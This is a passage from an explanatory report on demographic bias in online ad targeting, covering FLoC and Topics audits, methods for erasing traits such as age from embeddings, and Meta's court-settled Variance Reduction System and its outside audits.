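They then drew ten samples for each week of the year, 520 in total. Each sample averaged about 22,000 machines and matched the US population on race and income combined. The researchers ran Google's algorithm on each sample and counted how many cohorts had an excess of any racial or income group, at various values of t. For comparison, they calculated how often such excesses would occur by chance and also shuffled people's fingerprints at random.

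The real cohorts were no more skewed by race or income than the random ones. Since the groups clearly browsed differently, Berke and Calacci found this surprising, and they offer three possible explanations:

- The differences in browsing were too small to make cohorts over-represent any group.
- FLoC grouped people by interests that were independent of race and income.
- FLoC was bad at grouping people by their browsing history.

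The first two would be mildly reassuring about FLoC, but the third would make the result very weak evidence about other systems. An algorithm that groups people more or less at random passes any test of this kind, but it is also useless to advertisers.

Google engineer Ravichandran (2020) announced that grouping people by common interests improved recall by 350% and precision by 70% compared with random groups. Recall is the share of relevant people who were found, and precision is the share of people found who were relevant. But that evaluation compared several clustering methods on Google's private data about purchases and similar outcomes. Berke and Calacci note that Google's earlier work on the trial's algorithm hadn't used browsing histories, and that Google never published how useful the trial's cohorts were. FLoC's handling of domain names gives some support to the third explanation,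 since the algorithm couldn't detect that two sites covered the same subject.

The samples may also have been too small to show a modest skew. Google's cohorts had at least 2,000 people, but the researchers set the minimum at 30 so that each sample would produce enough cohorts to compare. Black people made up 13% of each sample, but in a random group of 30, their share would typically differ from that by about 6 points. If FLoC had shifted their share by another 2 points in a typical cohort, the extra variation would have been hard to see. In a cohort of 2,000, chance typically shifts the share by less than one point, so a 2-point shift would be noticeable, though still far below Google's threshold. The researchers got similar results with a minimum of 2,000, but each sample then had only a handful of cohorts.

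The study didn't test age or disability, and its findings can't be assumed to apply to them, because either trait might have a stronger effect than race or income on which sites people visit. Berke and Calacci also warn that a better clustering algorithm could reveal more about demographics. This is a particular concern with modern ad models, which train on clicks and purchases and are therefore much more likely than FLoC to find groups that behave differently.

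### Replacing clusters with named topics

One response to these problems is to use only groups that people can understand. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) sets web standards, and its architecture group (TAG) reviewed FLoC in *Early design review for the FLoC API* (2021). One member remarked that nobody can promise to avoid sensitive categories if an algorithm generates them. Another asked how an advertiser was supposed to know what to show a cohort called "43A7". In August 2021, Google replied that this and other feedback had convinced it to try a new design.

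Google announced the new design, Topics, in January 2022. Chrome would still infer people's interests from the sites they visited, but it could choose only from a public list of named topics, such as "Agriculture & Forestry". An early version had 469 topics, and Google staff removed categories generally considered sensitive, such as ethnicity and sexual orientation.

A reviewer can read a list of 469 topics in an afternoon and object to any that look sensitive, but can't do this with 33,872 unnamed cohorts. However, the list doesn't show who is assigned to each topic. If people interested in forestry are mostly men, an advertiser can use the topic to reach men. Google's *Building a more private web* acknowledges the related risk that websites might combine topics with other signals to infer sensitive information.

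Topics didn't last either, though for reasons unrelated to its treatment of sensitive traits. Google decided to keep third-party cookies in Chrome, which left advertisers with little need for a substitute. In October 2025 it announced in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* that it would retire Topics and several related tools, citing low adoption. Xiao (2025), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, added that other browser makers had shown no interest in Topics. About 13% of Chrome page loads used it at that point. By June 2026 the figure was 4.9%, and Xiao proposed removing the underlying code in Chrome 152.

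### Naming the groups inside newer ad models

Ad and recommendation systems still form groups without names. Meta's "interest clusters", described earlier, group users. Other systems group ads and posts, using short codes called semantic IDs. To make one, a system matches an item's embedding to the nearest of a fixed set of centres and records that centre's number. It then subtracts the centre from the embedding, matches the remainder to a second set, and so on.

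For example, the insurance ad's embedding was (1.0, 0.1). If the nearest centre is number 17, at (0.8, 0.3), the remainder is (0.2, −0.2). If the centre nearest to that remainder in the second set is number 5, the ad's code is 17-5. An ad with the code 17-9 would be broadly similar but differ in the details. *Enhancing Embedding Representation Stability in Recommendation Systems with Semantic ID* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding such codes to Meta's ad-ranking system improved its performance and made its predictions more stable. Like the numbers in an embedding, the codes have no stated meaning.

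An analyst can try to name such groups afterwards. The simplest way is to show a language model a sample from a group and ask what its members have in common. The analyst can then check the name by asking the model to predict which new items or users belong to the group.

*Interpret the Internal States of Recommendation Model with Sparse Autoencoder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of this to recommendation models. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a much longer list, in which almost every entry is zero for any given user. Ideally, each entry stands for one concept. The researchers generated a description for each entry and tested it by using it to predict which new user histories would activate the entry. They found hundreds of concepts they could interpret, even though the recommendation models had received only item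 numbers and no text. Changing an entry also changed the recommendations in the expected way, which is good evidence that the models were using these concepts.

This shows that people can recover the meaning of at least some unnamed structure. But the descriptions are about items, such as the films or products in a user's history, and an accurate description of what people click on may be a poor guide to who they are. Suppose a language model labels cluster 4,117 "crosswords and garden birds", and the label correctly predicts the behaviour of 95% of its members. People over 55 could still make up 65% of the cluster, compared with 28% of all users. An insurer that excluded the cluster from its ads would then be excluding mostly older people, even though the label doesn't mention age.

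A label also leaves out what distinguishes a cluster from similar ones. Two clusters might both be labelled "cheap city breaks", even though disabled people make up 12% of one and 2% of the other. The clustering model may have separated them because people in the first tend to watch videos with captions and book rooms near lifts, while the language model's labels include only the travel deals that dominate both. Labels are also a poor guide to who is missing from a cluster, because they describe the people in it.

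An analyst with tens of thousands of clusters can still use labels to decide which to examine first, starting with "mobility equipment" rather than "football scores", for example. But a label doesn't prove whether a cluster's members are disabled. Labelling also loses the privacy advantage of FLoC's test, because a company that names a cluster "people managing multiple sclerosis" has created a health-related label for every member.

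Even if every cluster passed a test of its membership, the ads could still be skewed. A relevance model combines a user's cluster with many other inputs, so it can treat older and younger members of the same cluster differently, much as a website could combine a FLoC number with a browser's language. Regular retraining can also change who is in a cluster, so a label or test result from March may be wrong by June.

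## Removing a trait from what the model has learned

Testing clusters does not change the embeddings that produced them. Engineers can instead alter the embeddings so that nobody can predict the trait from them, which researchers call erasure. Erasure goes further than unawareness because, if it succeeds, an analyst with Walter's embedding could guess his age no better than they could guess a random user's.

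### Training against an adversary

One way to do this is adversarial training, which adds a second network, the adversary, to the model. *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations* (2018) was an early application to recommendation. In an ad system, an encoder would turn each user's history into an embedding, and a predictor would estimate from the embedding whether the user will click. The adversary would use the same embedding to guess whether the user is over 55. Training repeats these steps:

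1. The encoder produces embeddings for a batch of users.
2. The predictor estimates who will click, and the adversary guesses who is over 55.
3. The training algorithm compares both sets of answers with the records and calculates a loss for each network, which is higher when its answers are worse.
4. It adjusts the adversary to lower the adversary's loss.
5. It adjusts the predictor to lower the prediction loss, and the encoder to lower the prediction loss while raising the adversary's.

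The encoder and predictor together minimise:

Prediction loss − λ × adversary's loss

The number λ sets how much accuracy the company will give up to hide the trait. Training minimises the prediction loss minus λ times the adversary's loss. Suppose one version of the encoder has a prediction loss of 0.20 and an adversary's loss of 0.30. A second version predicts slightly worse, at 0.22, but raises the adversary's loss to 0.69, the loss from random 50/50 guessing. If λ is 0.1, the totals are about 0.17 and 0.15, so training favours the second version. If λ is 0.01, the totals are about 0.20 and 0.21, so training favours the first.

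A trait can remain in what a model has learned even when the adversary predicts it no better than chance, as Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained networks on Twitter messages to predict either a message's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary predicted the writer's race, gender or age (18–34 or 35 and over). By the end of training, the adversary was right about 50% of the time, which is chance level in their data. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its embeddings, using the same design as the adversary and the same messages.

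| Task and trait | New classifier's accuracy without adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For age, adversarial training removed only 2.1 of the 9.4 percentage points above chance. A likely reason is that the encoder keeps changing during training, so the adversary always learns from embeddings that are about to change, while the new classifier could learn from the finished ones. Elazar and Goldberg also tried larger adversaries, higher values of λ and several adversaries at once. These all helped, but none removed the traits completely.

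Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) object in *KINDER* that most erasure methods count a trait as removed when one chosen adversary or test fails to detect it. Their method directly calculates what to remove, but it still defines removal relative to a chosen family of mathematical functions.

*10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) ran a broader test, applying eight methods to six datasets and then using software that automatically searches for the best classifier to try to recover the trait. At strong settings, methods that added randomness to the embeddings or rounded them coarsely brought the classifiers close to guessing. The others, including adversarial training, often left the trait easy to recover, even when the model's decisions treated the groups similarly. A company that stores one embedding per user and feeds it to many models therefore can't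 conclude from an even audience for one ad that the embedding is free of the trait.

### Erasing with a formula

Linear erasure removes a trait by calculation instead of training networks against each other. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) gives a formula that changes embeddings as little as possible while making the average embedding the same in both groups. A linear model multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight and adds up the results. If the group averages are equal, a linear model trained to guess the trait can do no better than give everyone the same score.

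This guarantee doesn't cover other kinds of model. Suppose that, after erasure, one number in the embedding is 0.5 for every younger user, 0.1 for half of older users and 0.9 for the other half. Both groups average 0.5, so a linear model learns nothing about age from that number. But a model that can measure the distance from 0.5 can identify every older user.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to the embeddings that four image models produced from face photographs, using 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. It then measured how often a classifier ranked a photo with the erased attribute above one without it, where guessing gives 50%. On the photos used to fit the formula, a linear classifier scored exactly 50%, as the mathematics requires. On new photos, linear classifiers scored 54–55% and neural networks scored 86–90%. The neural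 network result is the most relevant to advertising because modern relevance models are neural networks.

The study also tested a health trait, using chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung without revealing whether the patient had a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier ranked those with a tube above those without one 87% of the time before erasure and 77% of the time afterwards. LEACE also lowered a linear model's score for detecting collapsed lungs from 91% to 73%, because most patients with a tube have the condition and erasing tube status removed much of the information the two share. A neural network's score fell only from 92% to 90%.

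Newer methods also try to remove non-linear traces. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, reduce a statistical measure of dependence that is zero only when the embedding and the trait are unrelated. In their tests on text, classifiers still scored 8 to 14 points above chance after the best earlier methods, but close to chance after theirs. A trait may be spread over much of the embedding, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that strong erasure often means neutralising many dimensions at once, which can make what remains less useful.

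*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes a way to remove a trait while losing less of the other information. An encoder produces an embedding that must be independent of the trait, and a second network must rebuild the original from that embedding plus the trait. If the rebuilding works perfectly, the encoder has discarded nothing except the trait. On biographies labelled with 28 professions, the method lowered a classifier's accuracy on gender to about 56%, close to guessing, while another classifier could still identify the profession 74% of the time. At the same level of erasure, Akbari and colleagues' method gave 56% or 61% accuracy on profession, depending on whether it had the profession labels.

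The proof behind this method assumes that everything else in the embedding is unrelated to the trait. That is rarely true in advertising, since interests in retirement homes or student loans are closely tied to age. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that the training procedure may also fall short of the proof's conditions, and they caution that erasure doesn't guarantee fairness.

### Tests on recommendation systems

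The closest public evidence to advertising comes from systems that recommend films and videos. *LEGO* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) removed gender, age and occupation from user embeddings. Its method lowers an estimate of how much an embedding reveals about one trait, while limiting how far the embedding can move. To protect several traits, it makes a separate version of the embedding for each and blends them. The table shows results for gender with one recommendation model, LightGCN, on a dataset of a million film ratings by about 6,000 people. Quality is a score out of 100 for how well the top ten recommendations match films the user chose.

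| Method | Classifier's accuracy on gender | Recommendation quality |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 71.3% | 4.6 |
| Adversarial training | 64.2% | 2.2 |
| Matching the groups' distributions | 49.0% | 3.0 |
| LEGO | 51.2% | 4.5 |

Guessing gives 50% here because the accuracy figure counts men and women equally. LEGO removed almost all of the measurable trace of gender with little loss of recommendation quality, while adversarial training halved the quality and left most of the trace. When Yu and colleagues removed gender and age together, the classifiers' combined score fell from 67% to 51% with LightGCN and from 72% to 56% with a different recommendation model. The results for age are harder to interpret because a combined score doesn't show how close the age classifier came to guessing.

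No published test seems to have used disability as the trait or applied these methods to an advertising company's relevance model, though companies may have done either privately. The X-ray study is the closest health example, but a chest tube is visible in the image, whereas a relevance model would have to infer disability from scattered habits.

The LEGO experiment also tested the embeddings, not the recommendations. The 2018 paper on recommenders had already warned that someone might infer a trait from the recommendations. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) did so with ordinary systems without erasure, reaching 76% accuracy on gender and 47% on seven age brackets for the same film ratings. Always guessing the most common group would be right about 72% of the time for gender, since most people in the dataset are men, and about 35% for age, so the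 lists revealed little about gender and more about age. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Hayder, 2026) found that adding random items to such lists makes gender harder to guess but lowers the lists' quality.

If a recommender uses only an embedding that is truly independent of age, its recommendations must be independent of age too. An ad system has more ways to reintroduce age. Meta's ranking model combines a stored embedding with fresh signals, and erasing age from the embedding leaves those signals unchanged. Rival advertisers' bids can also skew the audience, even if the model's scores are identical across age groups.

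### The cost when groups respond differently

Suppose erasure works perfectly, so that embeddings have the same distribution among older and younger users. A model that uses only these embeddings must then give high scores to the same share of each group. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that this has a minimum cost whenever the groups really do respond at different rates:

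Error rate in group A + error rate in group B ≥ difference between their response rates

Suppose 12% of older users and 1% of younger users would respond to a hearing-aid ad. If the model predicts the same response rate for both groups, its error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 11 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 5.5% or more. For example, if the model predicts that 5% of each group will respond, it must be wrong about at least 7% of older users and at least 4% of younger users. Predicting 8% changes these minimums to 4% and 7%, which still add up to 11 points. Any prediction below 1% or above 12% raises the minimum total.

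This hardly burdens advertisers when the model makes yes-or-no predictions. Few people are more likely than not to click on a given ad, so a model could reasonably answer "no" for everyone. Its error rates would be 12% for older users and 1% for younger users, which add up to only two points above the minimum, and it would treat both groups alike. But an auction needs an estimated click rate for each person, and the same arithmetic applies to the average estimate. If the model's average is 6.5% in both groups, it underestimates the rate for older users by 5.5 points and overestimates the rate for younger users by the same amount.

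The hearing-aid seller would lose many responses because of this. Suppose its budget buys 1,000 impressions, and the model can't tell who is likely to respond within each age group. Showing the ad only to older users would bring 120 responses. If half of the eligible users are older, perfect erasure would split the impressions evenly between the age groups and bring 65. Older people who might want a hearing aid would see fewer ads for one, and the younger people who saw them instead would gain almost nothing.

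For a job ad, the rates might be reversed, with 12% of younger users and 1% of older users responding. Delivering the ad evenly again loses the advertiser 55 responses, but 500 impressions now go to older people who would otherwise not have heard about the job, and about five of them respond. Under the theorem, any departure from recorded behaviour is an error, whatever caused that behaviour. Older people may respond less because they expect employers to reject them. The error rate also doesn't include the opportunities that job seekers lose.

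A company can also settle for partial erasure. Zhao and Gordon show that the minimum total error falls by the size of the gap the company leaves in its predictions, so allowing a 5-point gap in the hearing-aid example lowers the minimum from 11 points to 6. They tested adversarial training on 1994 US census data, predicting who earned at least $50,000 a year, as 31% of men and 11% of women did.

| Strength of the adversary | Gap between men and women in predicted high earners | Sum of the two error rates |
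|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 27.5 points |
| Strong (5) | 3.2 points | 29.5 points |
| Very strong (50) | 2.8 points | 36.0 points |

In this case, most of the gap could be removed with little loss of accuracy, but trying to remove the rest reduced accuracy substantially. At the strongest setting, accuracy fell much further than the theorem requires, so the last increase in error came from the training method rather than an unavoidable conflict.

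Another approach keeps whatever part of the trait is tied to the response. *When Popularity Fails* (2026) proposes a recommender whose adversary also receives the true outcome, such as whether the user clicked. The encoder then has to hide only what the embedding reveals about the trait beyond what the click reveals. He and colleagues adapted LEACE in the same way. On the X-rays, this raised the linear model's score for collapsed lungs from 73% back to 87%, and tube status was no easier to recover among patients with the same diagnosis.

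This target is sensible for hearing aids, because the model can still learn that older people respond more. For the job ad, the same target would also preserve the difference in response rates, so the ad could still go mostly to younger people. Before choosing a method, a company has to decide whether a group's lower response rate is an acceptable reason to show it fewer ads of that kind.

### Erasure needs labels

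Every method so far requires the trait to be on record for at least some users. An adversary learns by comparing its guesses with true labels, and LEACE needs labels to calculate the group averages. The LEACE formula then works on people without labels, so a company could fit it on a labelled sample and apply it to everyone's embeddings.

That sample may have to be large. In the X-ray study, only about 100 of the images used for fitting showed a chest tube without a collapsed lung, while each embedding had 768 numbers. As a result, the guarantee for the version of LEACE that treats each diagnosis separately held only approximately on new images. For a disability that affects 1% of users, a company would need a random sample of about 10,000 people to get 100 who have it.

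The sample also has to resemble the users. Akbari and colleagues deliberately skewed a set of tweets so that African-American English made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones. The more they skewed the set, the more accuracy they lost in classifying sentiment when they erased race. A sample of disabled users drawn from one support forum could cause a similar problem, because their shared interests would be hard to separate from disability.

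Checking whether the trait is gone also requires labels. Elazar and Goldberg discovered the adversary's failure by training a new classifier, which required knowing each author's race, gender or age. Facebook could repeat that test for age, but for disability it would first need a source of labels.

### Training without labels

Some methods for protecting groups need no labels at all. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all users, so a model can do badly on a small group and still score well. Distributionally robust optimisation instead minimises the loss of the worst-off group above a certain size:

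Minimise the highest average loss of any group containing at least 5% of users

The company doesn't have to know who belongs to which group. Training can concentrate on the 5% of users with the largest individual losses, because no other group of that size can have a higher average loss. If disabled people make up 5% of users, their average loss can't be higher than the average for those users.

In adversarial reweighting, a related method, a second network gives more weight to the kinds of examples on which the model makes large errors, and the model trains to reduce the weighted loss. Unlike the adversary in erasure, this network does not predict a trait. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020) tested the method on three datasets and found that it improved accuracy for the worst-served protected groups on all three and overall accuracy on two.

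These methods protect people from inaccurate predictions, but an accurate prediction can also keep an ad from reaching them. Suppose older users click on the insurance ad 1% of the time, but a poorly trained model estimates 2.2%. The ad needed an estimate above 2% in the earlier auction, so it reaches older users only because of the error. Robust training would correct the error by moving the estimate towards 1%, and the ad would stop reaching them.

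Clicks also don't reliably show who is badly served. Many of the largest losses come from people who clicked by accident or on a whim, and giving them more weight teaches the model little about any group. In the 2020 paper, adversarial reweighting worked less well when the recorded outcomes contained errors.

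## Correcting who sees the ad

A company can also change which ads win the auction without changing the model's predictions. Meta's Variance Reduction System does this for housing ads, adjusting bids so that the people who see an ad resemble the people eligible to see it. Meta built the system under a settlement with the US government, so its targets and some of its results are public.

### The settlement

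HUD's 2019 charge against Facebook (now Meta) became a federal lawsuit because the company chose to have a court decide it. On 21 June 2022, the Justice Department filed its complaint and a settlement together. In the *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay a $115,054 penalty, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed. It also promised a system to reduce differences in sex and estimated race between the people eligible to see an ad and the people who actually saw it.

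The Justice Department said the settlement would end and the case would go to court if the government found the system inadequate. The two sides agreed on targets in January 2023, and the Justice Department (2023) wrote to the judge that the settlement would therefore run until 27 June 2026.

### Measuring the gap

An ad's eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The system weights these people by how many ads they saw. It then calculates two ratios for each group, such as men:

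Eligible ratio = all ad impressions that went to eligible men ÷ all ad impressions that went to eligible people

Delivery ratio = this ad's impressions that went to men ÷ all of this ad's impressions

The variance is half the sum, across all groups, of the gap between each group's share of the eligible audience's impressions and its share of the ad's impressions. Suppose men and women each account for 50% of the eligible audience's impressions, but 40% of the impressions of an ad for a flat go to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%, so moving 10% of the ad's impressions from women to men would close the gap. For race, the system uses four groups (Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else) and estimates who belongs to each from surnames and zip codes.

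Timmaraju and colleagues defend using the advertiser's targeting as a baseline because Meta already restricts it for housing ads, and because the remaining options, such as choosing a city, reflect whom the advertiser can serve. If everyone who fits the targeting counts as qualified for the ad, this baseline gives qualified people equal chances of seeing it, whatever their group. But some of them may not want to move, and the baseline doesn't account for any difference between groups in how many do.

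The baseline also depends on past delivery. If a city has equal numbers of men and women but women saw 60% of all ads there last month, an ad that goes 60% to women has no variance. One practical reason for this is that a platform can't show many ads to people who are rarely online. But *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer from the US advocacy group Upturn, argues that goals should not depend on earlier delivery.

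### Changing the bid

While an ad runs, the system repeats these steps:

1. After a set number of impressions, it counts how many went to each group, adds random noise to the counts and adds the results to running totals.
2. It compares the totals with the eligible ratios to see which groups the ad is under-serving.
3. When the ad next enters an auction, a component called the controller receives the viewer's embedding and the direction of each group's gap, but not its size.
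4. The controller decides whether to raise the bid, and the auction runs as usual.

The noise makes it hard to work out one viewer's race or sex from a change in the totals. Suppose each batch contains 100 impressions and the noise typically shifts the count of men by 5. After one batch, the measured share of men is off by about 5 percentage points. After 25 batches, the errors partly cancel out and the share is off by about 1 point. The measurements are therefore least reliable for ads with few impressions.

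A raised bid changes the auction formula as follows:

Total value = value of the impression to the advertiser × multiplier + ad quality score

Omar, a hypothetical user, is in the audience for the flat. Showing him the ad is worth $0.02 to the advertiser and the ad's quality score is 0.01, so its total value is 0.03 and it loses to a game ad at 0.05. Multiplying the $0.02 by 2.5 raises the total to 0.06, and the ad wins. Meta uses one fixed multiplier for every raised bid, chosen from past auctions so that about 40% of the raised ads come first. Timmaraju and colleagues also tested a version that lowers the bid whenever the controller doesn't raise it, with a multiplier that puts the ad last about 85% of the time.

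The controller learned whose bids to raise without access to any individual viewer's race or sex. Timmaraju and colleagues trained it on simulated auctions in which they adjusted bids at random. For each batch of impressions, the training data contained the viewers' embeddings and one noisy total, the number of impressions that went to under-served groups minus the number that went to over-served groups. The controller gave each viewer a score, and training adjusted the scores so that their sum came close to the batch's total.

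Suppose an ad is reaching too few men, and a batch of three impressions goes to two men and a woman. The total is +1, which doesn't show which viewer was the woman. Over many batches, though, embeddings typical of men appear more often in batches with high totals, so the controller learns to give them higher scores.

The score therefore works much like an estimated label, even though Meta attaches no label to the viewer. If each batch contained a single impression, the ideal score would be the probability that the viewer is a man minus the probability that the viewer is a woman. The system relies on the same information about sex that erasure tries to remove from the embedding, because without it the controller couldn't select which viewers' bids to raise.

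Meta trained separate controllers for sex and race, which vote on whether to raise each bid. A tie counts as a vote against, so the bid goes up only if both vote for it. In the version that also lowers bids, a tie apparently lowers the bid. If an ad is reaching too few men and too few Black users, the system would then bid less for a viewer who seems to be a white man, even though showing him the ad would help correct the shortfall of men.

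In a two-week test on Meta's platforms, the version that only raises bids cut the share of ads with a variance above 10% by 54% for sex and 30% for race. The version that also lowers bids cut it by 76% for sex and 54% for race. These results don't include the cost to advertisers or the number of people who saw each ad.

### Targets and official checks

The settlement set targets for the share of housing ads that must have a variance below 10% and below 5%, and these targets rose in stages during 2023. For example, the share of larger ads that had to have a variance below 10% for sex rose from 82.6% in April to 91.7% in December. The table gives the final targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which the Justice Department said were the vast majority of housing ads. The results come from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed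 Meta's compliance.

| Trait and maximum variance | Final target | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% of ads | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met its slightly lower targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions. But these percentages don't measure how much difference the system made, because some ads would have met the thresholds without it.

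Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied for each ad and got exactly the same percentages. It also tested Meta's calculations on artificial data. However, Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no test ads and had no access to Meta's internal data, so it could do little to check whether the totals were right. Guidehouse also received no information about costs.

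If the noise makes a group's count negative, Meta resets the count to zero. Guidehouse found that this can lower the measured variance of ads with few impressions, but considered the reset reasonable. Guidehouse's report cites a January 2023 agreement that defines the noise settings, although Imana and colleagues say Meta didn't tell the reviewer how much noise it adds.

### An outside test

In their 2025 audit, Imana and colleagues tested the system by running each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad and once undeclared. Meta applies the correction automatically to declared housing ads. The auditors couldn't use real housing ads because Meta requires advertisers to declare them, so they advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They expected the hair ad to skew towards Black women and the golf ad towards white men.

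Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions. The audiences came from North Carolina voter records and contained equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The auditors inferred race from location, as in the earlier paired-ad audits. With six ads, three audiences and separate tests for race and sex, they had 36 pairs.

Outsiders can't see the eligible ratio, so the auditors estimated it from the average audience of the corrected ads, which was 42% Black and 45% male. This method is circular because it assumes that the correction works. But Meta's audience size estimates suggest that the voters it could match to accounts were 43% Black and 45% male, which makes the auditors' estimate more credible.

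In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it. In 15 of them, the correction brought it below 5%. The tests of sex were less informative, because 15 of the 18 uncorrected ads already had a variance below 5%.

The corrected ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same budget, so the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of six pairs for the hair product ad, the corrected ad reached fewer people in both groups being compared, either Black and white people or women and men.

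Meta (2023) had said that the system would cover job and credit ads too. To test this, the auditors declared the hair product ad as each type in turn and ran it on three audiences.

| How the auditors declared the hair product ad | Black share of its audience |
|---|---|
| Not declared | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The employment and credit ads still had a variance above 10% when measured against the estimated eligible ratio of 42%. Meta had no legal duty to meet the housing targets for these ads and hadn't published other targets, so the variance doesn't prove it broke a promise. The result also comes from a single ad, which the auditors chose because they expected it to skew.

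That choice also affects the cost estimate. Ads for flats may skew less than ads for hair products or golf, and if so, correcting them should cost less. The correction also took a few hours to start working, so a 24-hour test gives it little time to settle.

The two copies of each ad went to different sets of voters so that the copies wouldn't compete with each other. Rival advertisers may therefore have bid more for one set than for the other, although repeating the test on three audiences reduces this risk. The auditors also had to assume that declaring an ad as a housing ad changes nothing else about its delivery. They couldn't see the bids, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the system raised the cost.

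### Meeting the targets without reaching more people

The settlement's variance measure is based on impressions, so it counts repeat views by the same person. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, the variance is zero, even though 100 times as many men as women saw the ad. They recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see an ad.

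Every ad above the minimum size also counts equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. To see how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political ads, because Meta publishes data on their size. The largest 19% had 79% of the impressions. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet the 81% target for race by correcting only the smaller ads, which would leave most impressions uncorrected.

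Imana and colleagues don't claim that Meta did this, and the Justice Department said the system would operate on all housing ads. They suggest separate targets for small and large campaigns, which would remove the option.

The formula, like the limit on FLoC's cohorts, gives small groups little protection. If Black users account for 8% of the eligible impressions in an area and an ad reaches none of them, the other groups' shares rise by 8 points in total. The variance is ½ × (8% + 8%) = 8%, which is still below the 10% threshold.

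Combinations of traits can disappear in the same way, because the system measures race and sex separately. If an ad's audience is half Black men and half white women, it is balanced on both traits, but no Black women or white men see the ad.

The settlement also allows levelling down, which makes groups equal by giving the better-served group less without giving the other group more. In an invented example, the flat's advertiser has $14 to spend, the eligible ratio is 50/50, and an impression on a woman costs 1 cent. Impressions on men cost more because rival advertisers want to reach them, and the price may rise as the system tries to win more of those auctions.

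| Delivery | Cost per impression on a man | Impressions on women | Impressions on men | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 2 cents | 600 | 400 | 10% |
| Corrected | 2 cents | 467 | 467 | 0% |
| Corrected | 2.5 cents | 400 | 400 | 0% |
| Corrected | 3 cents | 350 | 350 | 0% |

All three corrected results count as perfect under the settlement, even though men gain impressions only if their price stays at 2 cents. At 2.5 cents, women lose 200 impressions and men gain none. At 3 cents, both groups lose impressions, which happened in most of the hair product tests. Lowering bids carries a similar risk, because it takes impressions away from the over-served group without directly giving any to the other. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that the correction never reduce an ad's total impressions.

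### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler method. They divided a $20 budget into four campaigns of $5, aimed at Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used Meta's correction. In most of the 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group, so each person cost less to reach.

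This suggests that a fairer audience could cost less than it does under Meta's system. Splitting the budget may not always be fairer, since $5 buys fewer impressions in a group that costs more to reach. But the advertiser would know how much it had spent on each group, whereas Meta doesn't report how its correction changed the bids.

The auditors could split their budget because voter records gave them everyone's race and sex. Most advertisers have no such records, and housing advertisers can't select viewers by gender, according to Meta's developer guide, *Special Ad Categories*. Imana and colleagues propose that Meta split the budget itself, using the traits it already estimates. Meta's present system needs race only for group totals, but under this proposal Meta would have to sort individuals by race before showing them a housing ad, which might lead to a claim of disparate treatment.

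### Building fairness into the auction

Other researchers would change the auction or how advertisers bid in it. In their review of this work, Imana and colleagues describe a proposal by Elisa Celis and colleagues in which the platform limits how unevenly it shows an ad to different groups when it picks auction winners. Milad Nasr and Michael Tschantz keep the auction as it is and adjust an advertiser's bids so that its own ads don't discriminate by gender.

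An advertiser could adjust its bids without the platform's co-operation, but it would need some way to tell men from women. A limit in the auction needs the platform's agreement, but it can take account of every bid. This matters because rival bids can skew an ad's audience even if its advertiser bids equally for men and women. Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento proved more generally that a system made of fair parts can be unfair as a whole.

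These proposals must also specify who pays. In Omar's auction, the ad for the flat lost to the game ad by 2 cents. Under Meta's system, the housing advertiser pays for the higher bid, but the platform could cover the difference itself. Alexander Peysakhovich and colleagues study taxes and subsidies for this purpose, and warn that fairness constraints can discourage advertisers from taking part. In simulations by Joachim Baumann and colleagues, fairness rules could lead to levelling down unless the platform shared the cost.

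When the housing ad gains impressions, other advertisers also lose them. Zeyu Shen and colleagues look for ways to allocate ads that protect the other advertisers when some advertisers ask for a diverse audience. A game company might reasonably object to losing the chance to show Omar its ad because of a landlord's obligations, although showing one fewer game ad does little harm to society.

### After court oversight

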